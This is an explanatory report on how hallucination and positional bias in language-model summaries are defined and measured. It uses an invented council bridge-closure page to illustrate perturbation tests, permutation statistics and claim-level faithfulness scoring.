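# Measuring hallucination and positional bias in generated text

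## What hallucination and positional bias are

Hallucination and positional bias are two faults in text that language models generate. A model hallucinates when it writes something that its source does not support or, if it has no source, that the facts do not support. Positional bias occurs when the position of information affects an output, or a judgment of that output, but should not. Wang, Wang and Yang noted in their survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) that both are failures of robustness.

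A small invented case shows both. A town council's web page carries three updates, under a line stating that their order has no significance:

> Engineers closed the Harrow Street bridge on Monday after finding cracks in two steel beams. The council expects repairs to the Harrow Street bridge to take six weeks and cost £400,000. Buses 4 and 9 will run along Mill Lane until the Harrow Street bridge reopens.

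One model summarizes the page like this: "The Harrow Street bridge, built in 1931, closed on Monday because of cracked beams. The council expects repairs to take six weeks." The page does not give the year of construction. The rest of the summary is correct, and the added date does not make it any less fluent.

Another model writes: "Engineers closed the Harrow Street bridge on Monday because of cracked beams. The council expects repairs to take six weeks." Someone then moves the bus update to the top of the page and changes nothing else. The same model now writes: "Buses 4 and 9 are running along Mill Lane. Engineers have closed the Harrow Street bridge." The second version leaves out the cracked beams and the six-week estimate. The page supports every statement in both versions, so checking each one against the page finds no error, and the fault appears only when someone compares the two.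 Moving the update is a perturbation, a controlled change made to see whether the output responds as it should.

### How a language model writes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and the output so far. The system picks one token, appends it and repeats the step. If x is the input and y₁, y₂, … are the output tokens, step t draws yₜ from p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). According to *Text Generation*, a review of 257 papers by Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), most current text generation relies on this estimate of the next word.

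No step in this procedure compares a finished sentence with the source. "Built in 1931" is a likely continuation after the name of a bridge, even if the page contains no date. Once the date is in the text, the model conditions its later words on it, so one error can lead to others. The model also usually picks each token partly at random, so two runs on the same page can differ, and a single changed summary is weak evidence of positional bias.

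Attention carries information from the input to the next token. In each layer, every token takes in a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, with weights that sum to one. According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), most modern language models are "decoder-only", meaning a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it.

That restriction favours early positions. If three tokens each spread their attention evenly over every token they can attend to, the first token makes up a third of the mixture at the third token after one layer. After two layers its share is 11/18, because the second token had already absorbed part of the first. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a simplified, attention-only network this share approaches one as layers are added, whatever the text is about.

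Real models do not go that far. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds two components that the simplified network lacks or underweights: residual connections, which carry each token's information forward unmixed, and positional encodings, which often favour nearby tokens. Both shift influence towards the end of the input. The combined profile is often U-shaped, with early and late tokens counting for more than those in the middle, which is consistent with the "lost in the middle" effect in long inputs. Across 30 pairings of model and dataset, the average distance between the calculated profile and the measured influence of tokens was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only account. This is good evidence of a structural tendency, but it does not show whether a particular model's summary of the bridge page will change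 when the updates move.

### Faithfulness and factuality

An output is faithful if the source supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true. An output can have either property without the other. Suppose the bridge does date from 1931, and the council mistyped its estimate, which is really £450,000.

| Sentence in a summary | Faithful | Factual |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers closed the bridge on Monday. | yes | yes |
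| The council expects repairs to cost £400,000. | yes | no |
| The bridge dates from 1931. | no | yes |
| A lorry damaged the bridge. | no | no |

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) distinguish faithfulness from factuality in the same way in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*. They also note that some researchers treat the source as the "fact", which makes "factuality" mean the same thing as faithfulness.

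Ji and colleagues divide hallucinations into two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as in "The council expects repairs to take six months." An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as the date of 1931. The boundary between the two types depends on the definition used. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had earlier called a hallucination intrinsic whenever a summary misused material from the document. In one of their examples, a summary called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", although the article presented him only as a candidate's likely rival and did not confirm that he had been mayor. Under Ji and colleagues' stricter definition, such an error is intrinsic only if the article rules it out.

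Researchers also disagree about whether a true addition is a fault. Maynez and colleagues accepted such additions where they make a better summary. Ji and colleagues found that most researchers treat them with caution, because a reader cannot verify them from the source. Whether an addition is acceptable depends on how the summary will be used. A council might welcome the date of its bridge, while a hospital would have good reason to refuse any addition to a summary of a patient's record. A test of faithfulness flags both additions.

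All of this assumes a source text. Summarization and translation are grounded tasks, meaning that the output must be faithful to material in the input. When a model answers a question without a document, the task is not grounded, and the answer is judged against the facts. Some cases fall between the two. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who studies questions without documents might not, because it is true.

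Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to specify what counts as true, what the model can see and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Their definition of hallucination requires at least one false claim. They label a claim "unknown" if nobody can evaluate it and do not count it as a hallucination, so the definition might not cover the date of 1931.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark, redefines extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked, after the 2024 Paris Games, where the latest Summer Olympics were held, and it answers Tokyo. *HalluLens* classes this as a failure of factuality because the answer matches what the model learned, though it would count as a hallucination if measured against the facts. The distinction is reasonable because a model that invents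 things needs a different remedy from one that is out of date, but outsiders can rarely inspect training data. In this report, "extrinsic" keeps its older meaning of an addition to the source.

The choice of definition "directly shapes what a benchmark measures", according to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), but many studies leave that choice unclear. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) examined 64 evaluations in which people looked for hallucinations. Most checked outputs against the input. Only seven papers used outside knowledge, and 11 did not make clear what they compared outputs against.

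### Where position can matter

Position can matter in the input, the output and the judging. The reordered bridge page is an example of position mattering in the input, because the same updates in a different order led to a different summary.

Positional bias in the output means that errors are concentrated in one part of the text. A two-sentence summary leaves little room for this, but in a ten-page briefing on the bridge, the closing pages might contain more unsupported statements than the opening ones. A reviewer who sampled only the opening would then underestimate the error rate.

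Finally, positional bias can arise from the order in which a judge sees the candidates. If a model is asked which of two summaries of the bridge page is better and picks whichever comes first, swapping the summaries changes the verdict even though the texts are the same. Becker and colleagues list this order bias among the systematic failings of models used as judges.

### Claims, verifiers and error rates

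The first step in checking a summary is usually to split it into claims. A claim is one checkable statement, and it is "atomic" when no further split would be useful. The summary with the invented date contains four claims: the bridge dates from 1931, it closed on Monday, it closed because of cracked beams, and the council expects repairs to take six weeks. The split has to keep the word "expects". Liu and colleagues point out that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims, and a careless split can create an error that the summary did not contain.

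An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, estimates whether one text follows from another. It typically classifies the second text as following from the first, contradicting it, or neither. When the first text is the source and the second is a claim, these labels correspond roughly to a supported claim, an intrinsic hallucination and an extrinsic hallucination. A verifier is any model that decides whether a source supports a claim, so an entailment model can serve as one. An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model (LLM) prompted to score a text or to choose between two.

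All these tools make mistakes, and three numbers measure how often. The detection rate is the share of unsupported claims that a tool flags. The false alarm rate is the share of supported claims that it flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and one minus the false alarm rate.

Suppose several summaries of the bridge page yield ten claims, of which the page supports eight. A metric flags one of the two unsupported claims and two of the eight supported ones. Its detection rate is 1/2, or 50%, and its false alarm rate is 2/8, or 25%. Its balanced accuracy is (50% + 75%) / 2 = 62.5%. A metric that never flags anything would have higher plain accuracy, since it would classify eight of the ten claims correctly and the first metric classifies seven. But its balanced accuracy would be (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%, the level of chance. Plain accuracy overrates metrics that miss errors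 because supported claims usually outnumber unsupported ones.

### Early findings, 2019–2020

The term "hallucination" came from computer vision, where, according to Ji and colleagues, it was first a favourable term for techniques such as sharpening an image with plausible detail. Much of how we now describe both hallucination and positional bias comes from later research on summarization. Those studies tested much older systems, so their error rates do not apply to current models.

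Lead bias, a preference for the opening of a document, was the first positional bias that summarization researchers examined closely. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, asked people to mark the important sentences in 100 news articles. Nearly 60% of the selections fell in the first third of the article and about 15% in the last, consistent with journalistic convention. The researchers then used a word-overlap score with a maximum of 100 to compare the output of 13 summarizers with the reference summaries and with the article's first three sentences. Every system scored about 40 against the reference summaries but between 52 and 79 against the first three sentences, so the systems had largely learned to reproduce the article's opening.

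*Earlier Isn't Always Better* (Jung, Kang and colleagues, 2019) extended the question to nine collections of documents. For each document, they found the set of sentences that best matched the human summary, then measured how much of that set they could recover by taking sentences from a fixed position. In Newsroom, a large news collection, the opening sentences recovered 37.8% of the set and the closing sentences 4.4%. The opening had no such advantage in academic papers or meeting minutes, and in film scripts the last sentences were more useful. Lead bias therefore comes from the training data as well as the architecture. It is reasonable for news but becomes a fault when the same system summarizes minutes.

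Faithfulness was poor in the same period. Kryściński and colleagues read 200 summaries and found factual inconsistencies in 60. One summary misidentified a teacher who had tackled a gunman as the shooter.

In the most detailed count, by Maynez and colleagues, three annotators examined five summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four written by machines and one by a journalist. Between 73% and 79% of the machine summaries contained hallucinated material, as did 77% of the journalists'. The dataset used each article's introductory sentence as its summary, and that sentence often held facts missing from the rest of the article, so systems trained on it learned to add details too. Intrinsic hallucinations appeared in 17% to 20% of the machine summaries but only 7% of the journalists'. More than 90% of the machines' extrinsic hallucinations were false, while the journalists' additions were presumably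 true.

The same study included an early test of an entailment model as a metric. The model's scores correlated with human judgments of faithfulness at 0.43, compared with at most 0.20 for word-overlap measures. Maynez and colleagues warned that such a metric is easy to game, because a system can always pass by copying the first sentence of the source.

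## Defining robustness when many different outputs are acceptable

Robustness has a simple definition when a model chooses from a fixed list of labels. Suppose a model sorts messages to the town council into complaints and enquiries. Someone collects 1,000 messages unlike those in the training data, perhaps because they come from another town or contain many typing errors, and labels each one by hand. If the model labels 870 of them correctly, its robust accuracy is 87%. Wang and colleagues write this quantity as

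E[f(x′) = y′], with (x′, y′) drawn from D′.

Here x′ is a message, y′ is its correct label, f(x′) is the model's label, and D′ is a distribution of messages that differs from the training distribution. The bracket equals 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise, and E denotes the average.

A tester can obtain D′ by collecting inputs from a new setting or by perturbing inputs that already have labels. A perturbed input also needs a correct label, which may differ from the original. Misspelling a word in a complaint leaves it a complaint, so the model should give the same answer as before, but rewriting it as a question about bus times makes it an enquiry, so the answer should change. Wang and colleagues consider these two kinds of test complementary. A model that gave every message the same label would pass every test where the label should stay the same and fail every test where it should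 change.

They limit the formula to tasks with discrete labels. They write that robustness is "less well defined" for generated text, mainly because no reliable metric relates f(x′) to y′ when both are open-ended texts.

### Why the formula fails for generated text

A page has no single correct summary y′. One good summary of the bridge page opens with the closure and another with the repair estimate, and a short one might reasonably leave out the buses. The formula could require f(x′) to be any acceptable summary instead of a particular one. Since nobody can list all the acceptable summaries, a tester can only state conditions that each must meet.

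It is also hard to know whether a perturbation changes the set of acceptable outputs. This is a problem even for labels. Wang and colleagues cite a study of common text perturbations in which many altered examples either lost their original label or divided the human raters. Summaries are harder because the perturbation has to preserve every acceptable output, not just one label. If we add a sentence about a school fair to a complaint, it is still a complaint, but if we add the same sentence to the bridge page, a summary may legitimately mention the fair.

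Tran (2026) tested whether the 68 text perturbations in the software library *perturber* preserve meaning. An LLM judge compared 313 pairs of original and perturbed texts. It rated the meaning as the same in every pair that differed only in layout, padding or conventions such as date formats, and in 74% of pairs with word-level changes such as typos and synonyms. The average was 67% for all perturbations intended to preserve meaning and 15% for those intended to change the content. Some verdicts are doubtful. For example, the judge accepted a rewrite beginning "Why did the capital of France" as equivalent to "What is the capital of France". A person should therefore read a sample of the perturbed inputs, whatever the judge's average score.

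Even with a valid perturbation and a good reference summary, the equals sign in the formula has no obvious meaning. "The bridge closed on Monday" and "On Monday the bridge shut" use different words for the same content, while replacing "six weeks" with "six months" changes one word and makes the summary wrong. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) pointed out that text has no standard measure of distance. For images, the size of the change to the pixels provides one.

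Michel and colleagues proposed a way to handle this for machine translation. They studied attacks that alter words in a source sentence to make its translation worse, and counted an attack as successful only if it damaged the translation more than the source. An attack meets this condition when s + d > 1, where s is the similarity between the original and altered source, from 0 to 1, and d is the proportional fall in the translation's score against a reference.

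In one French–English test, unrestricted word replacement lowered the translation score by 26% with a source similarity of 0.74, for a sum just under 1. Swapping letters inside words lowered the score by 24% with a source similarity of 0.87, for a sum of 1.10. The gentler change was better evidence of a fault, but its higher sum is partly due to the similarity score, which counts shared runs of characters and so falls little when two letters change places. The method also needs a reference translation, so it does not solve the problem of the missing y′.

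### Requirements that replace the reference answer

Software testers face a similar problem when they cannot say in advance what a program should output, and they often check a relation between two outputs instead. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought this approach to language processing with two kinds of test that need no correct label. An invariance test makes a change to the input that should not affect the output, and a directional expectation test makes one that should move the output in a known direction.

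When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in tweets to airlines, Google's sentiment model changed its prediction in 20.8% of cases. Adding a negative phrase such as "You are lame" made the model's rating more positive by over 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. Sentiment ratings are easy to compare because each is a single number. For summaries, the tester has to state the expected relation between outputs in terms of the claims they make.

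Reordering the bridge page is an invariance test. The updates are independent, so moving the bus update to the top may change the summary's wording but should not change its claims. This test cannot detect a fault that occurs in the summaries of both versions.

Deleting the repair estimate from the page tests for directed change. The six-week claim should then disappear from the summary, and if it remains, the model is not taking it from the page. The result means little if the original summary never mentioned the estimate. Changing "six weeks" to "nine weeks" can reveal more, because it distinguishes a model that uses the new figure from one that omits the estimate or repeats the old figure.

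An absolute requirement applies to a single output. For a summary, the requirement is that the page supports every claim. This catches "built in 1931" without any perturbation, but it needs a verifier and does not penalize omissions. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) uses a narrower requirement that a program can check. One prompt asks for exactly two answers separated by six asterisks. When Kodavali and Singh perturbed the prompt to ask for four answers, they changed the program to match. This method needs no reference answer, but the program checks only the form of the response, so four invented answers would pass.

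The last substitute compares distributions of outputs. The tester generates many summaries from each version of the page and measures how much the two collections differ in meaning. The tester does not have to list the important claims first, so the method can reveal unanticipated changes. It does not show whether a change is an improvement, and a general similarity measure may treat "six weeks" and "six months" as nearly the same.

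The table applies the four requirements to five invented summarizers, each with a different fault.

| Fault | Bus update moved: same claims? | Estimate deleted: six-week claim gone? | Original page: every claim supported? | Bus update moved: similar text overall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adds "built in 1931" | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Omits the estimate when the buses come first | fail | pass | pass | fail |
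| Still writes "six weeks" after the deletion | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Writes "six months" when the buses come first | fail | pass | pass | probably pass |
| Always writes only "The Harrow Street bridge is closed" | pass | pass | pass | pass |

No single requirement catches every fault. The summarizer that writes one sentence meets all four requirements, so a tester also needs to specify what a summary must include.

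The summarizer that always adds the date is stable, yet every summary it writes contains an unsupported claim. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) formally defines this kind of failure for question answering. The model answers a question once by always choosing the most probable token, then 15 more times with random sampling. If all 16 answers have the same meaning and are wrong, the answer is a "self-consistent error". Repeating the question does not expose such an error. Paraphrasing it might, if the answer changes, but comparing outputs cannot expose an error that appears in all of them.

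### How recent definitions combine stability and correctness

Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, describe robustness as the degree to which an output "remains stable or correct" when the input changes. Because of the "or", this description covers a model that is stable but unfaithful, adding 1931 to every summary, as well as one that writes a different but faithful and acceptable summary each time. Their fuller working definition requires consistent performance and includes accuracy, factuality, safety and fairness, so it would exclude the first model, but it gives no way to weigh these properties against one another. They acknowledge that the field has no standard definition, which makes studies hard to compare. They also warn that enforcing consistency too rigidly could make a model less able to adapt to new inputs.

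Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, separate the properties and add them up:

L(f(x), y) + α · L(f(x′), y′) + β · d(L(f(x)), L(f(x′))).

L is a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The expression adds the loss on the original input, the loss on the perturbed input weighted by α, and the distance d between the two outputs weighted by β. The tester uses the perturbation that makes this total largest. The weights make the trade-off between the terms explicit, and an error that appears in both outputs still raises the total through the two loss terms.

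The formula has two weaknesses for summaries. Its losses depend on the reference answers y and y′, which open-ended tasks lack, and its consistency term compares losses instead of texts. If the original summary adds a false date and the reordered one adds an equally serious false cost, the losses match and the distance is zero, although the content has changed.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, object to measuring consistency over a whole output, because a perturbed response can stay similar overall while one name, number or conclusion changes. Suppose a perturbation leaves 19 of a briefing's 20 segments identical and reverses the meaning of the other. If each unchanged segment has a similarity score of 1 and the reversed one has a score of 0, the average looks excellent at 0.95, but the lowest segment score is 0.

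Li and colleagues built this idea into a method for training summarizers. They split the outputs for the clean and perturbed inputs at punctuation marks, match the resulting segments by meaning, and penalize those that drift furthest. They suggest single propositions, such as one numerical claim, as a finer unit but leave that to future work. The finer unit is better for testing because a segment that gives the right cost but the wrong duration can still look close to the original. Segment drift also measures only the distance from the clean output. If that output already contained "built in 1931", a perturbed output that repeated the date would show no drift, so the tester still has to check each claim against the source.

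### Separating the effect of a perturbation from chance

Suppose a tester wants to test a summarizer of the bridge page for positional bias. The tester moves the bus update from last place to first. This perturbation is valid because the page states that the order has no significance and each update names the bridge, so none depends on the one before it. If the bus update had said "until it reopens", moving it to the top would have made "it" unclear, and a different summary might have been reasonable. The same move in a news article could also justify a different summary, because order there usually signals importance.

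The expected relation is that the summary is as likely to include the repair estimate after the move as before it. The tester compares the outputs by checking whether each summary states that the council expects repairs to take six weeks. The tester decides all of this before looking at any outputs.

The next step is to run the model repeatedly on both the unchanged page and the reordered one. These invented results come from two models, with ten runs on each version.

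| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of the original page that include the estimate | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Summaries of the reordered page that include it | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Pairs that disagree, both from the original page | 20% | 53% |
| Pairs that disagree, one from each page | 66% | 52% |
| Chance of so large a difference if order has no effect | 2% | 66% |

The baseline is how often summaries of the original page differ from one another. Ten summaries form 45 pairs, and for model A, nine of those pairs (20%) differ, meaning that only one of the two summaries includes the estimate. Pairing each original summary with each reordered one gives 100 pairs, of which 66 differ. Model A's summaries therefore vary much more across the two versions than they do from sampling alone. Model B's summaries differ in about half the pairs even when the page is unchanged, and moving the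 update doesn't increase that rate.

The last row comes from a permutation test. The tester pools a model's 20 summaries, ignores which version of the page each came from, and considers every way of dividing them into two groups of ten. For model A, only about 2% of the divisions produce a gap at least as large as nine against three. For model B, about 66% produce a gap at least as large as six against four. Only model A's result counts as evidence of positional bias.

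Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, developed a general version of this procedure. They replace the yes-or-no question with a similarity score based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They score pairs of outputs from the original input and pairs with one output from each input, then measure how much the two sets of scores differ. To find out how large a difference chance would produce, they shuffle the outputs between the two inputs and recalculate, which requires no further runs of the model. They shuffle outputs rather than scores because scores that share an output are not independent.

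In one test, the researchers asked models a healthcare question and added an instruction to act in a certain role. GPT-4's answers showed no detectable shift for any of four medical roles, such as doctor or nurse, but did shift when it had to act as a comedian. The answers of Gemma-2-9B, a smaller model, shifted for three of the four medical roles and for none of the four unrelated ones, the opposite of the expected pattern. The researchers also expected a shift when GPT-4 had to answer as a child or as a robot from the future, but the test didn't detect one.

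Rauba and colleagues explain that a null result means only that the chosen similarity score showed no difference. They also found that changes were harder to detect with longer inputs, so a null result on a long document deserves particular caution.

A null result is more convincing if the same test detects changes that should occur. Rauba and colleagues therefore paired control perturbations, such as a new name for a patient, with target perturbations, such as a cholesterol level that calls for different advice. A model should respond to the target perturbations but not to the controls. The best model depended on the false positive rate allowed, with Phi-3 ahead at a limit of 1% and Mistral-7B at 5%.

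The significance threshold also depends on the number of comparisons. Model A's 2% falls below the usual 5% threshold, which applies because the tester chose the repair estimate in advance. A tester who examined four claims and reported the one that changed would need a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction, which Rauba and colleagues suggest for testing several perturbations, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For four tests that gives 1.25%, so model A's result would no longer qualify without more runs.

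Model B leaves out the estimate in about half its summaries. The order of the updates is not the cause, but the omissions are still a serious fault if readers need the estimate, whatever the baseline. The absolute requirement against unsupported claims also applies regardless of the baseline. If "built in 1931" appears in one summary out of ten, that summary breaks the requirement, even if the error was random.

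### Whether hallucination is a robustness failure

Some hallucinations do not obviously fit any definition of robustness, which concerns what happens when conditions change. If a model adds "built in 1931" to its summary of the council's unaltered page, no condition has changed, and the addition looks like a plain error. Calling it a robustness failure risks stretching the term to mean quality in general.

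Zhang and colleagues classify hallucination as a failure on inputs outside the training distribution, so the relevant change is between training and use. This works for a question about an event that happened after training ended, but less well for the bridge page, because notices about roadworks are ordinary text and a model can hallucinate on them too.

Many hallucinations have the same cause as familiar robustness failures. Wang and colleagues report that some researchers trace such failures to spurious correlations, which are cues that accompany the right answer in training but do not determine it. Kumar and Mishra describe a positional case in which a model learns that the answer usually appears in a certain sentence of the passage and goes wrong when it appears elsewhere. The same kind of shortcut can cause an error on an unperturbed input. In an example from *Distributional Semantics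 Tracing* (2025), a prompt describes a little-known person called Elon Ganor, but concepts associated with Elon Musk come to dominate the model's internal representation.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tested whether spurious correlations cause hallucination, using training data in which certain family names tended to go with particular personal attributes. The correlation led to confident hallucinations that detection methods missed. This is good evidence that a spurious cue can cause hallucination, but it does not show how many hallucinations in ordinary use arise this way. A model could also learn a false date from its training data and repeat it without any misleading cue.

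Evidence that harmless changes alter the error rate is a more direct answer to the objection. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination in computer code, 17 models hallucinated at rates that depended on how the request was framed. The rates for requests framed as documentation and as questions differed by 21 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 34). That is a large effect, but some of it could be legitimate, because a request for documentation may not be quite the same task as a question.

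Paraphrases provide a cleaner test of robustness. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) focuses on cases where a model answers a question correctly but fails on a paraphrase of it. Such a model may well know the answer, and the wording causes the error, which makes this a robustness failure in the strict sense.

Other hallucinations persist however someone phrases the question. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes two versions of Llama 3 that made the same error on a medical benchmark. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, one version made the error more consistently than the other. The paper suggests that errors which vary with the prompt probably come from uncertainty or guessing, while persistent ones probably come from misconceptions or partial knowledge acquired in training. The objection therefore holds for persistent errors but not for those that an equivalent prompt removes.

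Telling them apart requires many versions of each question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) used 30 paraphrases per question, along with different instructions and sampling settings. Overall error rates can hide changes, because new errors can cancel out corrections. When Tran replaced words with ones that people easily confuse with them, about fifty of each model's answers changed, but its accuracy barely did.

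Judging whether a rewording caused an omission also requires the sampling baseline. Suppose "built in 1931" appears in three of ten summaries under one instruction, and a single summary under a reworded instruction omits it. The rewording may have had no effect, since another run under the original instruction would probably have omitted the date too.

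## Checking generated text against a source document

Checking whether a source supports every claim in a summary does not require a reference summary. Summaries from current models still need this check. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites Vectara's leaderboard, which tests how faithfully models summarize a given document. In October 2026, the latest models from four leading developers hallucinated at rates between 6.5% and 19.2%.

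Most faithfulness metrics follow some version of the same procedure. They split the output into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, find the relevant passages in the source, score how well those passages support the claim, and combine the scores.

### Splitting the output into claims

The simplest unit to check is the sentence, but one sentence can mix supported and unsupported claims. "The Harrow Street bridge, built in 1931, closed on Monday because of cracked beams" contains three claims, and the source page supports two of them. Splitting the sentence into atomic claims and checking each one separately shows which part is unsupported. A language model usually does the splitting, which requires more computation and can introduce errors.

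Models also differ in how finely they split text into claims. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) had six models list the factual claims in news articles. Gemma-27b listed 14 per article on average and GPT-4o listed 22. One unsupported claim lowers the share of supported claims by about 7 percentage points in a list of 14 but by 4.5 in a list of 22, so scores are comparable only if the same model did the splitting. The study checked the article's claims against the summary, the reverse of the usual direction. This measures omissions, so it would penalize a summary that says only "The Harrow Street bridge is closed".

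Written rules make the splitting of text into claims more predictable. *PremiseCheck* (2026), a system for checking peer reviews of scientific papers, instructs its model to write each claim as one self-contained sentence, stay close to the reviewer's claim and add no facts. The model puts evaluative words such as "limited" or "convincing" into separate opinion statements. When the reviewer asks a question, the model keeps only what the question presupposes.

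Making a claim self-contained is called decontextualization. In "Engineers closed the bridge on Monday. It should reopen in six weeks", the second sentence becomes "The Harrow Street bridge should reopen in six weeks". A mistake at this step can cause a supported sentence to be counted as an error. If the model replaced "It" with "Mill Lane", the source would no longer support the claim.

In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much decontextualizing and splitting claims helps verifiers. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite the claims in 12 datasets and ran ten verifiers on the results. Decontextualization changed no verifier's average score by more than 0.3 points, and splitting changed none by more than 0.5.

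Splitting can matter more when checking a whole summary. Hobbs and Hinson's system caught 33 of 57 unsupported multi-sentence news summaries, while a single model that read each summary as a whole caught 21. The system was right and the single model wrong on 15 summaries, eight of them because the system read one sentence at a time. The numbers are small, but the explanation is plausible because one wrong detail is easy to miss in an otherwise correct summary.

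### Scoring each claim against its best passage

Let c₁, …, cₘ be the claims in a summary. For each claim cⱼ, the system selects K passages from the source, pⱼ₁ to pⱼₖ, and a verifier M gives each pair of claim and passage a support score from 0 to 1. The usual formula keeps the best score for each claim and averages over the claims:

score(cⱼ) = max[M(cⱼ, pⱼ₁), …, M(cⱼ, pⱼₖ)]

score(summary) = [score(c₁) + … + score(cₘ)] / m.

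In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) apply this formula to sentences instead of atomic claims. They use embeddings to select the source sentences closest in meaning to the summary sentence. The formula takes the maximum over passages because one supporting passage is enough. Averaging would give every claim a low score, since most passages in a document concern something else.

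The bridge page is short enough that we can compare each claim with all three updates. These are invented scores for the summary with the added date.

| Claim | Closure update | Repair update | Bus update | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge dates from 1931. | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| The bridge closed on Monday. | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| The bridge closed because of cracked beams. | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
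| The council expects repairs to take six weeks. | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.96 |

The summary's score is (0.04 + 0.97 + 0.95 + 0.96) / 4 = 0.73.

Taking the maximum causes two kinds of error. The claim "Buses 4 and 9 will probably use Mill Lane for about six weeks" gets a low score because it follows from the repair and bus updates together, but neither supports it alone. Conversely, if a fourth update revised the estimate to nine weeks, the claim about six weeks would still score 0.96 against the old update, because the passage that contradicts it doesn't affect the maximum.

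### How averaging hides a serious error

Suppose two briefings on the bridge each make 40 claims. In the first, 39 claims score 0.96 and one, a false and dangerous statement that the bridge is safe for lorries, scores 0.04. The average is 0.94. The second briefing is faithful throughout but paraphrases more freely, and every claim scores 0.90. The first briefing has the higher average, although it is the only one with an unsupported claim.

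A strict rule accepts a text only if every claim in it passes a threshold, such as 0.5. This rule rejects the first briefing and accepts the second. Si and colleagues describe the same rule for a single claim split into atomic facts. The claim counts as supported only if the document supports every fact.

The strict rule is more likely to reject a faithful text the more claims it contains. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, one model wrongly rejected 10.9% of supported claims. If such mistakes were independent, a fully faithful summary with four claims would pass 63% of the time (0.891⁴), and a faithful briefing with 40 claims only 1% of the time. The strict rule is therefore practical for short outputs, or where a person reviews the rejected claims. For a long briefing, a list of low-scoring claims is more useful than a single verdict.

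Neither rule accounts for how much an error matters. The false year and the false safety statement each count as one claim, so a tester who cares about the difference has to assign weights or set stricter thresholds for certain subjects. Keeping the raw scores also helps. Zhong and Litman (2025) found in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* that continuous scores reflected a checking system's abilities more reliably than binary labels on four long-document datasets.

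### Types of error

The verifier M can work in several ways, and its design limits the errors it can detect. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) list categories of error in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*. Their annotators labelled each sentence in 2,250 machine summaries. The examples below apply six of the categories to the bridge page.

| Type of error | Example |
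|---|---|
| Relation | Engineers reopened the bridge on Monday. |
| Entity | Engineers found cracks in two stone arches. |
| Circumstance | Engineers closed the bridge on Tuesday. |
| Reference | The bridge closed on Monday. They will run along Mill Lane. |
| Link between statements | Engineers closed the bridge and then found the cracks. |
| Information from outside the source | The bridge dates from 1931. |

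Pagnoni and colleagues also tested which types of error each metric detects. They correlated each metric's scores with the human labels, then left out one group of errors and recalculated the correlation. A large drop meant the metric had been detecting that group. The metrics they tested are old, but several of their weaknesses come from designs still in use.

### Question answering and entailment

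QuestEval, a metric from 2021, uses one model to generate questions from the text and another to answer them, then compares the answers found in the source with those found in the summary. If the summary answers "When was the bridge built?" with 1931 and the source has no answer, the claim loses points. Each claim requires several model runs, so the method is slower than getting a single verdict from a model of the same size.

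This method cannot detect an error that no question addresses. A question generator will probably produce a question about when the bridge closed, but may not produce one about whether engineers found the cracks before or after closing it. Pagnoni and colleagues found that the two question-answering metrics they tested correlated negatively with errors in references and links. They suggested that the training questions had focused too much on entities. Comparing the answers can also go wrong when two answers mean nearly the same thing but share few words, such as "six weeks" and "a month and a half".

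SummaC, an entailment metric from 2022, compares every source sentence with every summary sentence. One version combines the scores with a fixed rule, and another uses a small trained layer. The bridge page and its two-sentence summary form six pairs, while a 500-sentence report and a 20-sentence summary form 10,000. Each comparison takes little compute, and *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) includes entailment among the lighter methods for systems without specialized hardware.

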